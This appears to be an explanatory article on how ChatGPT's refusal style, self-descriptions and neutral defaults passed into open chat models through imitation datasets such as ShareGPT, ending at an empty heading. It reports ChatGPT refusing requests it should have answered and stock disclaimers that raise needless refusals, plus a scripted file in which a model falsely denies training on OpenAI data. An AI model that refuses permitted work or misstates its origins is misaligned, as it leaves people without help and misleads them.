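# How early ChatGPT's refusals, persona and values spread into open models

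## What is copied when one chatbot is trained on another

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. During 2023, many developers built their own chatbots by taking an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further) and training it on answers that ChatGPT had written. This cost far less than paying people to write examples. It also exposed the new models to ChatGPT's defaults, meaning what it did when neither the user nor the operator (the business that runs the service) had asked for anything else. These defaults included how it declined requests, what it said about itself, and how it presented moral and political disputes.

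### ChatGPT's defaults at release

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sent ChatGPT 1,706 prompts, many of them deliberately offensive, and labelled the replies by hand. A refusal usually combined an apology, a statement that the model could not comply, and an appeal to some value that the request would violate. ChatGPT told a joke about men when asked, but apologised when asked for one about women and called derogatory jokes inappropriate. The wording of refusals varied so little that a simple statistical classifier, using only single words and phrases of up to three words, distinguished them from other replies with 90.6 percent accuracy. "Cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were among the most useful terms. Refusals varied more in how they handled the request. Of the 646 replies counted as refusals, 346 rejected the request outright, while 215 answered a related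 and more acceptable question instead.

It helps to distinguish refusal style (the wording, length and moral tone of a refusal) from the choice of which requests to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes this distinction with a rubric that sorts refusals by style. One class is for a bare apology and statement of inability, others are for replies that give reasons, and another is for replies "expressing a judgment of the user's request".

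ChatGPT also often described itself. Two days after the launch, a reporter for TIME (2022) asked it whether it was conscious, and its reply included "I don't have thoughts, feelings, or experiences". A week later, Tarran (2022), in *A chat with ChatGPT*, published a greeting in which the chatbot named OpenAI as its maker and denied having emotions or a physical presence. A persona claim is a statement like these, in which a model describes what it is, who made it, or what it can feel or believe. Such claims are unreliable. In the TIME interview, ChatGPT first described itself as "always learning and improving", then contradicted this a few questions later by replying that it could store nothing from the conversation. A persona claim could also serve as a refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which sorts the refusals found in training datasets, has a separate class for replies such as "As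 an AI, I do not have personal preferences".

On contested questions, ChatGPT's default was a balanced, cautious paragraph. A columnist in Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour*, writing a couple of weeks after release, thought it was recognizable as a bot because it declined to offer an opinion on almost anything. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, collected 26,903 answers in English and 17,522 in Chinese from the preview website and asked volunteers how these differed from human answers to the same questions. The volunteers found ChatGPT formal, orderly, unemotional and neutral on sensitive topics. It tended to define the main concept, proceed step by step and close with a summary. Its English answers averaged 198 words, against 143 for the human ones, but the researchers had added "Explain like I'm five" to many of the questions,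 so these lengths don't purely reflect its default behavior.

### How OpenAI produced them

A chat model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. A base model has no consistent way of responding, and may follow a question with more questions if similar pages usually continue that way. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts with the answers the model should give.

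*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote demonstration answers for the fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked several model-written answers from best to worst, and a separate reward model learned to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers received higher predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors also recorded whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group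 of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Even within that group, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time.

OpenAI (2022) reported training ChatGPT with the same methods but somewhat different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. They then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning several times. The people doing this work followed company guidelines. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) cites instructions not to complete requests for illegal content and to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported more details from the guidelines, which date from July 2022 and which OpenAI revised that December. Under a heading on "culture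 war" topics, the guidelines allowed ChatGPT to supply an argument for using more fossil fuels. On genocide or terrorist attacks, it could only describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

The neutral paragraph was therefore policy, but the constant self-identification seems to have been partly an accident. OpenAI's launch announcement listed as a limitation that the model "overuses certain phrases, such as restating that it's a language model". It attributed this to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to reinforcement learning that had pushed too hard on the reward model's scores. By February 2023 OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered. Anyone who copied from the outputs alone had no way to tell which of these behaviors OpenAI had intended.

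### Why imitation copies the wording

In this kind of training the model that writes the example answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, call the practice model imitation: a developer collects a proprietary model's outputs and fine-tunes another model on them. Their training objective was the standard one for language models. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the student's parameters θ should minimise

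L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

added up over every answer in the dataset. Each term measures how surprised the student would be by the next token that the teacher in fact wrote. The term is near zero if the student gave that token a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Only the tokens of the answer count; the user's words appear as context.

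Reuter and Schulze recorded ChatGPT refusing a sincere Quora question about how destructive a bomb made from all the uranium in the world would be. The reply opened "As an AI language model, I am not programmed to promote violence" and ran to 82 words. Nine of them state the decision: "Therefore, I cannot provide an answer to this question." In the other 73, ChatGPT identifies itself, warns about nuclear weapons, mentions treaties and ends with an appeal for peaceful solutions. The training objective has one equally weighted term per token and no separate term for the decision, so roughly nine in ten terms concern the wording around it.

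A student might already decline this question every time, but in such varied language that only one reply in a hundred opens with "As". The first term of its loss is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). For a student that opens with "As" nine times in ten, the first term is about 0.1. Both refuse every time, but training still pushes the first student towards the second's wording, at "As", "an", "AI" and each later word of the reply. A human reader would find "Sorry, I'd rather not answer that" an equally good refusal, but it is a bad prediction under the training objective.

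Learning ChatGPT's stock opening probably also makes a student model more likely to refuse. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, and in ChatGPT's answers the words "As an AI language model, I" mostly led into a refusal or a disclaimer. A student that starts an answer this way is therefore likely to continue with a refusal, and one that uses the opening too often may also refuse too often.

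People loosely call all of this distillation, but strictly speaking, distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave 60 percent to "I'm" as the first token, 30 percent to "As" and 10 percent to everything else, a distilled student would train on those figures, while an imitating student would see only the token the teacher produced. Gudibande and colleagues add that people doing distillation normally know the teacher's architecture and training data, which a commercial interface hides. The difference matters less for stock phrases, because a phrase the teacher uses constantly will also appear constantly in its sampled answers.

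### Three routes from one model to another

The most direct route is for a developer to choose to train a model on a teacher's answers. Stanford researchers did this in March 2023 with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that they fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* describes how other open projects repeated the "Alpaca formula", and warns that a student will also reproduce its source's biases. Vicuna, another LLaMA descendant, was trained on real ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

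A default can also pass through AI feedback, in which a developer trains one model on another's ratings or preferences. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* contrasts it with OpenAI's reliance on human raters. Anthropic's engineers write a list of principles, a model judges how well answers meet them, and those judgments guide the reinforcement learning. The judging model can come from another company, and Gudibande and colleagues mention RLHF or Constitutional AI with the target model, the one being imitated, as a possible extension of imitation. Because the teacher only chooses among answers the student wrote, a preference for caution or balance would probably pass this way more easily than particular wording.

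Web contamination occurs when one model's outputs enter another's training data through ordinary web pages, without anyone choosing to include them. Such outputs appeared online quickly. In April 2023 the programmer Willison (2023), in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, noted hundreds of bot accounts posting the phrase. Vice's *AI spam is already flooding the internet* covered a spam network of at least 59,645 Twitter accounts and a stock refusal, "I cannot generate inappropriate content", that bots were posting on Twitter. By January 2024, according to Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024), such phrases were common enough for amateurs to use them to identify machine-written text. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, explained that many of the sites publishing these phrases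 had little or no human oversight, so nobody caught the messages before they were published.

Web text later collected for a new base model may include these pages. Developers can filter them out, and some still look for the same words. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) gives the instructions for a model that screens AI-written user prompts. The model should flag a prompt that uses "As an AI language model" in an assistant's voice, but pass one in which the supposed user is complaining about the phrase.

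### Copying or common cause

Two chatbots can behave alike without one having learned from the other. Their developers may have started from similar web text, hired similar raters and worried about similar bad press. Some of what chatbots have in common also predates ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues took their standard for a good assistant, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from work that Amanda Askell and others had published in 2021. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which Google's DeepMind published in September 2022, had raters test a chat agent against written rules. It cites both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant, so these laboratories were reading one another's work before ChatGPT existed. Several of them would very likely have built chatbots that politely refuse to explain bomb-making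 even without ChatGPT to copy.

Short phrases are hard to interpret for the same reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined refusals that come without explanation. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, 72 percent of these were the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models also had fixed templates, including "I can't assist with that request." Meta's model could have learned the sentence from OpenAI's outputs, but it is also about the plainest way to decline in English, and two companies could easily arrive at it separately.

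Scholars who trace how manuscripts were copied give most weight to shared errors, because two scribes can write the same correct reading independently but seldom make the same odd mistake. For chatbots, the equivalent evidence is a shared detail that their developers would have no common reason to produce, such as another company's model naming OpenAI as its maker. A shared denial of being human is weaker evidence, because commercial caution might lead any company to train its model to say that.

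Training dates offer another way to test whether a model copied a habit from ChatGPT. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that over 80 percent of the LLaMA models' training data came from 2017 to 2020 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Those snapshots predate ChatGPT. If LLaMA lacks a ChatGPT habit and a version fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers has it, old web text cannot be the whole explanation. Experimenters can also train the same base model on increasing amounts of a teacher model's output to see whether it becomes more like the teacher.

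The natural control is a chatbot trained on examples written by people. The Decoder points to OpenAssistant, a project that collected its data from human volunteers. If such a model shows the same habit, that strengthens the case for a common cause, provided the volunteers wrote their own answers. Both explanations can also be true, since a developer who already wanted a cautious assistant had a reason to train it on ChatGPT's answers.

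If copying dominates, one company's choices could reappear in many products. That is one way to get algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same system or on shared parts, and perhaps outcome homogenization, where the same people get a bad result from every system more often than chance predicts. It would also make path dependence more plausible. A process is path-dependent when different early events could have led to a different lasting result. For chatbots, this would mean that if OpenAI had used other contractors or guidelines in 2022, the industry's assistants would have had different manners years later. That is a stronger claim than that ChatGPT came first and others resembled it.

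## The 2023 datasets built from ChatGPT's answers

Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023, and Vicuna and Koala followed on 30 March and 3 April. All three chatbots were LLaMA models fine-tuned on text that OpenAI's models had written. A fourth chatbot, GPT4All, was trained on data collected in the same weeks. The developers used different OpenAI models to generate the answers and removed different things from the answers before training. Both choices affect what each chatbot could have inherited from ChatGPT.

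### Alpaca and its teacher

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) took its 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model in the same family as ChatGPT but separate from it. OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-003 through its API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model.

The researchers began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written. Using a method called self-instruct, they showed text-davinci-003 some of these pairs as examples and had it write and answer more instructions of the same kind. Generating the data cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA then took three hours on eight high-end graphics processors and cost less than $100.

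Five of the student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test, in which Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003. Alpaca had therefore picked up that model's brevity as well as its ability to follow instructions. Because its training data came from text-davinci-003, Alpaca is poor evidence about ChatGPT in particular. If a model trained only on Alpaca's data calls itself "an AI language model", it may have learned this from text-davinci-003 or from another source.

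### ShareGPT and Vicuna

Vicuna's developers had a more direct source in ShareGPT, a tool that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public web link. Steven Tey announced it on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, having built it with Dom Eccleston as a Chrome extension and an iPhone shortcut. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, people used it more than 4,500 times in the first few days. The announcement invited people to share their "wildest" conversations, so the collection was not a representative sample of what ChatGPT wrote. People may have posted refusals because they found them absurd, or left them out because they found them dull.

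About 70,000 of these conversations went into the first Vicuna. Its developers were students and faculty from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, who called themselves the Large Model Systems Organization, or LMSYS. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training cost around $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion one. The team kept the cost down by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. It paid nothing for the answers, since ShareGPT's users had already obtained them from ChatGPT.

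OpenAI released GPT-4 only 16 days before Vicuna came out, so most of these answers were probably from the older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Later versions of Vicuna used about 125,000 conversations, according to the documentation for LMSYS's FastChat software.

### From a browser to a model's weights

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT a question in January 2023, got a refusal that began "As an AI language model", and clicked the ShareGPT button. The extension copied the conversation to ShareGPT's server and returned a public link. LMSYS later downloaded that conversation and tens of thousands of others through ShareGPT's API.

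The copy was still a web page. FastChat's *clean sharegpt*, the group's cleaning script, converts such pages to plain formatted text and removes stray text such as the label of the "Copy code" button. It discards conversations that are almost empty, those in which the user and the chatbot do not alternate, and those whose first question and answer duplicate another conversation's. It also discards any conversation in which the user or the chatbot wrote "openai" or "chatgpt".

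"AI language model" is not on that list, so the script would keep the refusal in this example unless someone in the conversation named OpenAI or ChatGPT. It would often remove a direct answer about the chatbot's origins. A copy of WildChat, a later collection of conversations, on Hugging Face includes one from April 2023 in which a user asked GPT-4 what it was. The answer began "I am an AI language model" and named OpenAI as its creator. The script would have removed that conversation because it contained the company's name. Its rules would therefore make a student model less likely to name the wrong maker, but would leave most of ChatGPT's manner of refusing in the data. This version of the script is probably newer than the first Vicuna, because it also handles ChatGPT plugins, which most users got only in May 2023.

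LMSYS then cut long conversations into segments that fitted the model's limit of 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's. As in other imitation training, only the chatbot's words counted towards the loss. The group's later paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports three passes over the data, with 128 segments per update of the model's parameters. The refusal in our user's conversation would therefore have contributed to three updates, each making ChatGPT's wording slightly more probable.

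LMSYS published the resulting weights but kept the conversations private, so people who downloaded Vicuna could not look up the January conversation that had influenced the model.

The group also had a way to give Vicuna its own identity. SkyPilot's *Vicuna*, a guide to repeating the training on rented machines, reproduces a sample file from LMSYS with more than 500 scripted conversations about who the model is. In the scripts, the model says that its name is Vicuna and that LMSYS made it. When asked whether it was trained on OpenAI data, it answers "No", which would have been false for the real Vicuna. LMSYS offers the file as dummy data for trying out the code, and it is unclear whether the released model was trained on it.

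### Koala and GPT4All

Koala came from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), a university laboratory. Its developers chose web dialogues, focusing on conversations with "highly capable closed-source models such as ChatGPT", according to documentation quoted in the European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* entry. The team collected about 60,000 ShareGPT dialogues and had roughly 30,000 left after removing duplicates and non-English text, according to *A dialogue model for research purposes by UC Berkeley*, a short summary of press coverage. It added 87,000 examples from HC3, in which Guo and colleagues had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Only 26,903 of the English answers in that corpus were ChatGPT's, so people must have written some 60,000 of the examples Koala took from it. Koala's training data also included Alpaca's examples and several older sets of human preferences.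 Any habit Koala shares with ChatGPT therefore came from a minority of its training data or from a source other than ChatGPT.

The company Nomic AI built GPT4All to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) complain that GPT-4 refused a wide variety of questions with the "now infamous" prefix "As an AI Language Model, I cannot...". Between 20 and 26 March they sent about a million prompts from public datasets to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the API version of the model behind ChatGPT. They used a program that maps similar texts close together to find and delete whole clusters of refusals, garbled replies and very short answers, which left 437,605 prompt-answer pairs. They don't report how many of the deleted answers were refusals. Many were not, since they removed one entire prompt collection because it produced so many one-word answers.

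GPT4All's developers spent about $500 on OpenAI's API and $800 on computing, including experiments. Training the final model once cost around $100. The project contrasts with Vicuna because it used much the same teacher model but tried to remove the refusals. That filter would not have removed ChatGPT's other habits, such as its orderly summaries and its balanced paragraphs on contested topics.

### How often the stock phrases occurred

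*SoFA* (2024), a paper about making models follow rules, uses two versions of the ShareGPT dataset. One has 86,000 dialogues. The other, known as "uncensored", has 53,000 because its makers deleted text that matched a list of strings, such as answers beginning with "I'm sorry". If both versions came from the same pool, the filter removed 33,000 dialogues, or 38 percent, which is a rough upper limit on the share containing stock refusals.

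The true share of refusals was probably well below that. ChatGPT also writes "I'm sorry" when a user points out a bug in its code, and a string filter cannot tell this apology from a refusal. The figure also covers every string on the list, so it does not show how often "As an AI language model" alone appeared. Still, the people who made the uncensored version thought such phrases were common enough to justify removing more than a third of their data.

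Because LMSYS never released Vicuna's data, other developers used copies of uncertain origin. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction datasets, used a reconstruction that an anonymous account had uploaded to Hugging Face. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) used a version with around 160,000 examples, nearly twice the 86,000 in *SoFA*. The papers also differ on which model wrote the answers. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists about 90,000 conversations with ChatGPT or GPT-4, while *AIR* (2025), a study of preference data, calls its copy "GPT-4-generated". Two models trained on "ShareGPT" may therefore have learned from quite different amounts of refusal text, so comparing them requires knowing exactly which version each one used.

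### Larger collections

ShareGPT contained only the conversations people chose to post. UltraChat, which a research team released in May 2023, instead had ChatGPT generate both the user's messages and the assistant's, producing about 1.5 million dialogues. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model on them to make UltraLLaMA, and *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, also used UltraChat. ChatGPT's questions are probably less hostile and strange than those of real users, and so provoke fewer refusals. A model trained on UltraChat would therefore get many examples of ChatGPT's ordinary explanatory style and comparatively few of its refusals.

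Other projects recorded real use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes a million conversations between users and 25 models, including Vicuna, that LMSYS gathered on its free website. LMSYS removed personal information where it could but kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them. The answers come from many models, so training on the whole collection would not simply copy ChatGPT, but a developer who used Vicuna's answers would pick up ChatGPT's habits indirectly.

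WildChat is closer to ShareGPT in content. *ReSURE* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on conversations, describes it as a million exchanges between ChatGPT and 204,736 users, in 68 languages. WildChat-50M, a 2025 successor, pairs the same users' prompts with new answers from dozens of open-weight models. OpenHermes, a 2023 compilation, merged several existing datasets in which GPT-4 had written most of the answers.

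A dataset's name is not enough to establish what a model inherited from ChatGPT. WildChat-50M, for example, keeps the questions people asked ChatGPT but replaces its answers with those of other models. A model trained on it learns from those answers, and ChatGPT influences only the choice of topics. UltraFeedback, a set of ratings by GPT-4, likewise takes prompts from ShareGPT and UltraChat but collects new answers from a range of models.

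### Why answers written by people lost out

In 2023, developers could choose from several datasets of answers written by people. About 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote around 15,000 examples for its Dolly model. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 161,443 messages in its 66,497 branching conversations, including both sides of each conversation, all languages and many alternative replies. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the survey kept 22,079 English prompts. LIMA, from a team led by Meta researchers, contained only 1,000 examples, chosen for quality.

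Model-written answers were much cheaper and faster to collect than human-written ones. Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost less than one cent each. If each took a person ten minutes to write, the full set would take more than four years of full-time work. Nomic AI collected its million answers in a week, while Databricks employees wrote an average of three each. Only a company with thousands of employees or a project with thousands of enthusiasts could collect even a modest number of human answers.

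Training on ChatGPT's answers also seemed to produce better chatbots. When LMSYS had GPT-4 grade replies to 80 questions, Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's, although LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific". In May 2023, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, the paper that introduced UltraChat, described Vicuna as widely acknowledged to be the best open chat model.

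The advantage is harder to find in tests with fixed answers. Anand and colleagues report averages over seven reasoning benchmarks, in which the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 63.1 and its LLaMA base model 63.0. An OpenAssistant model, trained on human-written data, scored 61.0, but its base, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, was weaker and scored 58.9. The OpenAssistant model therefore improved more over its base than Vicuna did. This is only one comparison, and reasoning benchmarks don't measure how pleasant a chatbot is to use, but it suggests that some of Vicuna's lead over the human-trained models came from its base model.

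John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also warned that imitation could make a student model invent facts, The Decoder reported. His example was a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the student already has this information, it learns to recall the title, *Solo*; if not, it learns to produce a confident title anyway. A much larger teacher model supplies thousands of answers that the student has no basis for. Answers from human experts carry some of the same risk, because they too can contain facts that a small model lacks. The warning did little to outweigh a saving of this size.

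### What OpenAI's terms said

Developers knew that OpenAI had restricted this use of its models. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons: the terms for text-davinci-003 "prohibit developing models that compete with OpenAI", LLaMA's license was non-commercial, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. LMSYS made its Vicuna demonstration subject to OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's license and ShareGPT's privacy practices. The license in BAIR's *Koala* cites the same three documents and limits the weights to academic research.

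These restrictions affected how the models were labeled more than whether people made them. The rule applied to models that compete with OpenAI, and university groups could argue that a research demonstration did not. ShareGPT made the rule harder to apply, because the people who trained on its text were usually not the people who had accepted OpenAI's terms and produced it.

LLaMA's license mattered more to developers than OpenAI's restrictions, as Nomic AI's response to requests for a commercially usable GPT4All shows. The company repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model with a permissive license, but still built the data from OpenAI's answers. Dolly and OpenAssistant avoided OpenAI's restrictions because their examples did not have to come from an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant's license allows commercial use. That was the strongest practical reason for a company to prefer human-written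 data, though some developers combined it with model-written data. Nomic AI added Dolly's examples to the training data for a later GPT4All model, for a total of 739,259 pairs.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

By early 2024, reviewers on the Chrome Web Store's *ShareGPT* page were complaining that the extension no longer worked, and *ReSURE* describes the API as closed. Copies of its conversations remained available. They preserve ChatGPT's answers from 2022 and 2023, so they don't reflect any later changes OpenAI made to how ChatGPT declines requests.

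Researchers still train on these datasets. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models*, from March 2025, calls ShareGPT and HC3 widely adopted for fine-tuning. In April 2025, *AIR* took instructions from 58,674 entries in a copy of ShareGPT. *ReSURE*, in August, used ShareGPT, WildChat, UltraChat and OpenAssistant. In January 2026, *ShapLoRA*, which tests a more efficient method of fine-tuning, used UltraChat and Alpaca, by then almost three years old. Old datasets are convenient for such experiments because earlier papers used them, which makes the results easier to compare.

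Few people will ever talk to these laboratory models. The Dutch chatbot in *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) was meant for the public, and its training mixture is well documented. In its first stage of fine-tuning, 85 percent of the examples came from a Dutch version of UltraChat, for which the developer had GPT-4-turbo generate new conversations. This version kept the 2023 dataset's design and its reliance on an OpenAI teacher, but the answers came from a newer model with its own defaults.

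## The Berkeley experiment on imitating ChatGPT

In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley published the first controlled measurement of what a student model learns from ChatGPT. Several of them had built Koala that spring. Many people then believed that cheap imitation had nearly closed the gap between open models and OpenAI's. To test this, the researchers trained student models on different amounts of ChatGPT's text and measured the models' style separately from their knowledge and skills.

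### The students and the tests

The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned three base models: the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from the HC3 corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat service. The experiments used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text. The researchers also tested the original base models, so the web text those models had already learned from can't explain any difference between them and the fine-tuned versions.

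For the human ratings, 71 crowd workers compared a student model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair of answers. The researchers left out programming questions and non-English prompts because they didn't expect the workers to judge them reliably. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the paper, puts the cost of the ratings at about $5,000.

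The workers rated about 70 percent of the best student model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more ChatGPT text soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model did improve them. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. Its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

### Style

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers to a prompt vary, so they also had it answer a second time. The similarity between its two answers gives a rough upper limit on how closely a student model could match the first.

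| Measure | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
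| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student model wrote lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT. The first 20 million tokens produced more than half of the possible change on every measure.

The list figure covers only prompts for which ChatGPT wrote a list, so a student that answered everything with a list would score 100 percent. The length correlation is harder to inflate, since a student that wrote long answers to everything would not match ChatGPT's variation from prompt to prompt. The correlation rose from slightly below zero to 0.62, so the student had learned something about when ChatGPT writes longer answers.

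The experiment did not include a model trained on answers written by people. Any well-organized set of answers might have made LLaMA sound more authoritative, so the tone result alone is weak evidence that it copied ChatGPT in particular. The close match in length and structure is better evidence.

One of the paper's examples shows how style could mislead the raters. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a numbered list and a closing paragraph that began "Overall". The student used the same structure, down to the "Overall", but its list was wrong. It claimed, for example, that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard algorithm has no critic. A crowd worker with no background in the subject could easily have preferred the student's answer.

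### Knowledge

But accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 17 percent correctly before training on the broad mixture of conversations and only 10 percent afterward. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling the test. Training on these raised the smaller model's score to 22 percent and the larger one's to 27 percent. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task is much more feasible than matching it on all tasks.

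These scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge because an answer has to match the reference exactly. A student model that has learned to write paragraphs may know the answer and still lose the point. The prompt in the 2024 version specifies "one to two words at most", but that may not fully undo a habit learned from tens of thousands of chats. The researchers also suspected a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests. The 6,000 questions probably contained few of the facts in the test, so training on them may have improved the scores mainly by teaching the models to give short answers using what they already knew.

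The researchers scored MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so long-winded answers could not affect the result. Broad imitation still brought little or no improvement. The same was true of programming problems and, in the 2024 version, of school mathematics. Larger base models did better on all of these tests.

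The 2024 version also includes an exception for news summaries, where the broad mixture raised the smaller model's score from 22.1 to 28.7, nearly as much as training on ChatGPT summaries did (29.2). This score counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a model can raise its score by learning what a summary should look like. Gudibande and colleagues also softened their conclusion. They had called imitation "a false promise" in 2023, but in the later abstract they wrote that it can help models follow instructions and avoid toxic output, though it falls short in many other ways.

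### Toxicity

The result most relevant to ChatGPT's refusals came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into offensive text. The Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated what the models wrote. Student models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than LLaMA, and toxicity fell as training data increased. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation was that the student "learns to abstain in a similar fashion to ChatGPT".

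That explanation is plausible, but they reported no count of refusals. A student model could also lower its toxicity score without refusing, by responding to an offensive sentence with a calm paragraph. Training on polite answers written by people might have had the same effect.

Later work supports the idea that reducing toxicity requires only shallow changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the superficial changes made by chat training from the rest. Adding only the superficial changes to a base model was enough for safety and detoxification, but left a gap on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. This fits the Berkeley result but doesn't establish that the Berkeley student models refused requests.

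The Berkeley paper supports a narrower claim than its statement that students inherit ChatGPT's "safety and toxicity guidelines". The researchers measured toxicity scores, but not how the students worded refusals, which requests they declined, how they described themselves, or how they handled moral and political questions.

### Why style needs less data

Nearly all of ChatGPT's answers show its manner, but very few contain any particular fact. The Berkeley mixture had about 87,000 examples. If half of them ended with a summary, the student model got more than 40,000 demonstrations of that habit, all pushing its parameters in the same direction, while the name of a minor novelist might appear once. The base model could also already write lists and formal prose, so it only had to learn to use them more often. But it had to learn from scratch any fact missing from its original training data,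 using a dataset roughly a thousand times smaller.

*LIMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the 1,000-example dataset of the same name, generalizes this idea as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. Gudibande and colleagues held much the same view.

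If repetition is what matters, students should learn a habit that suits every prompt sooner than one that depends on the question. Their style figures partly test this. Authoritative tone reached its maximum by 20 million tokens, while the list figure was still rising between 80 and 150 million, perhaps because the student had to learn which questions ChatGPT answers with lists. By the same reasoning, a student should learn how ChatGPT words a refusal sooner than it learns which requests ChatGPT refuses, though the Berkeley data can't confirm this.

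The hypothesis is less convincing as a general rule. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and that suitable training could help a model take in new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Part of the dispute is about words, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters and critics have worked without precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities".

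### Students that learned to reason

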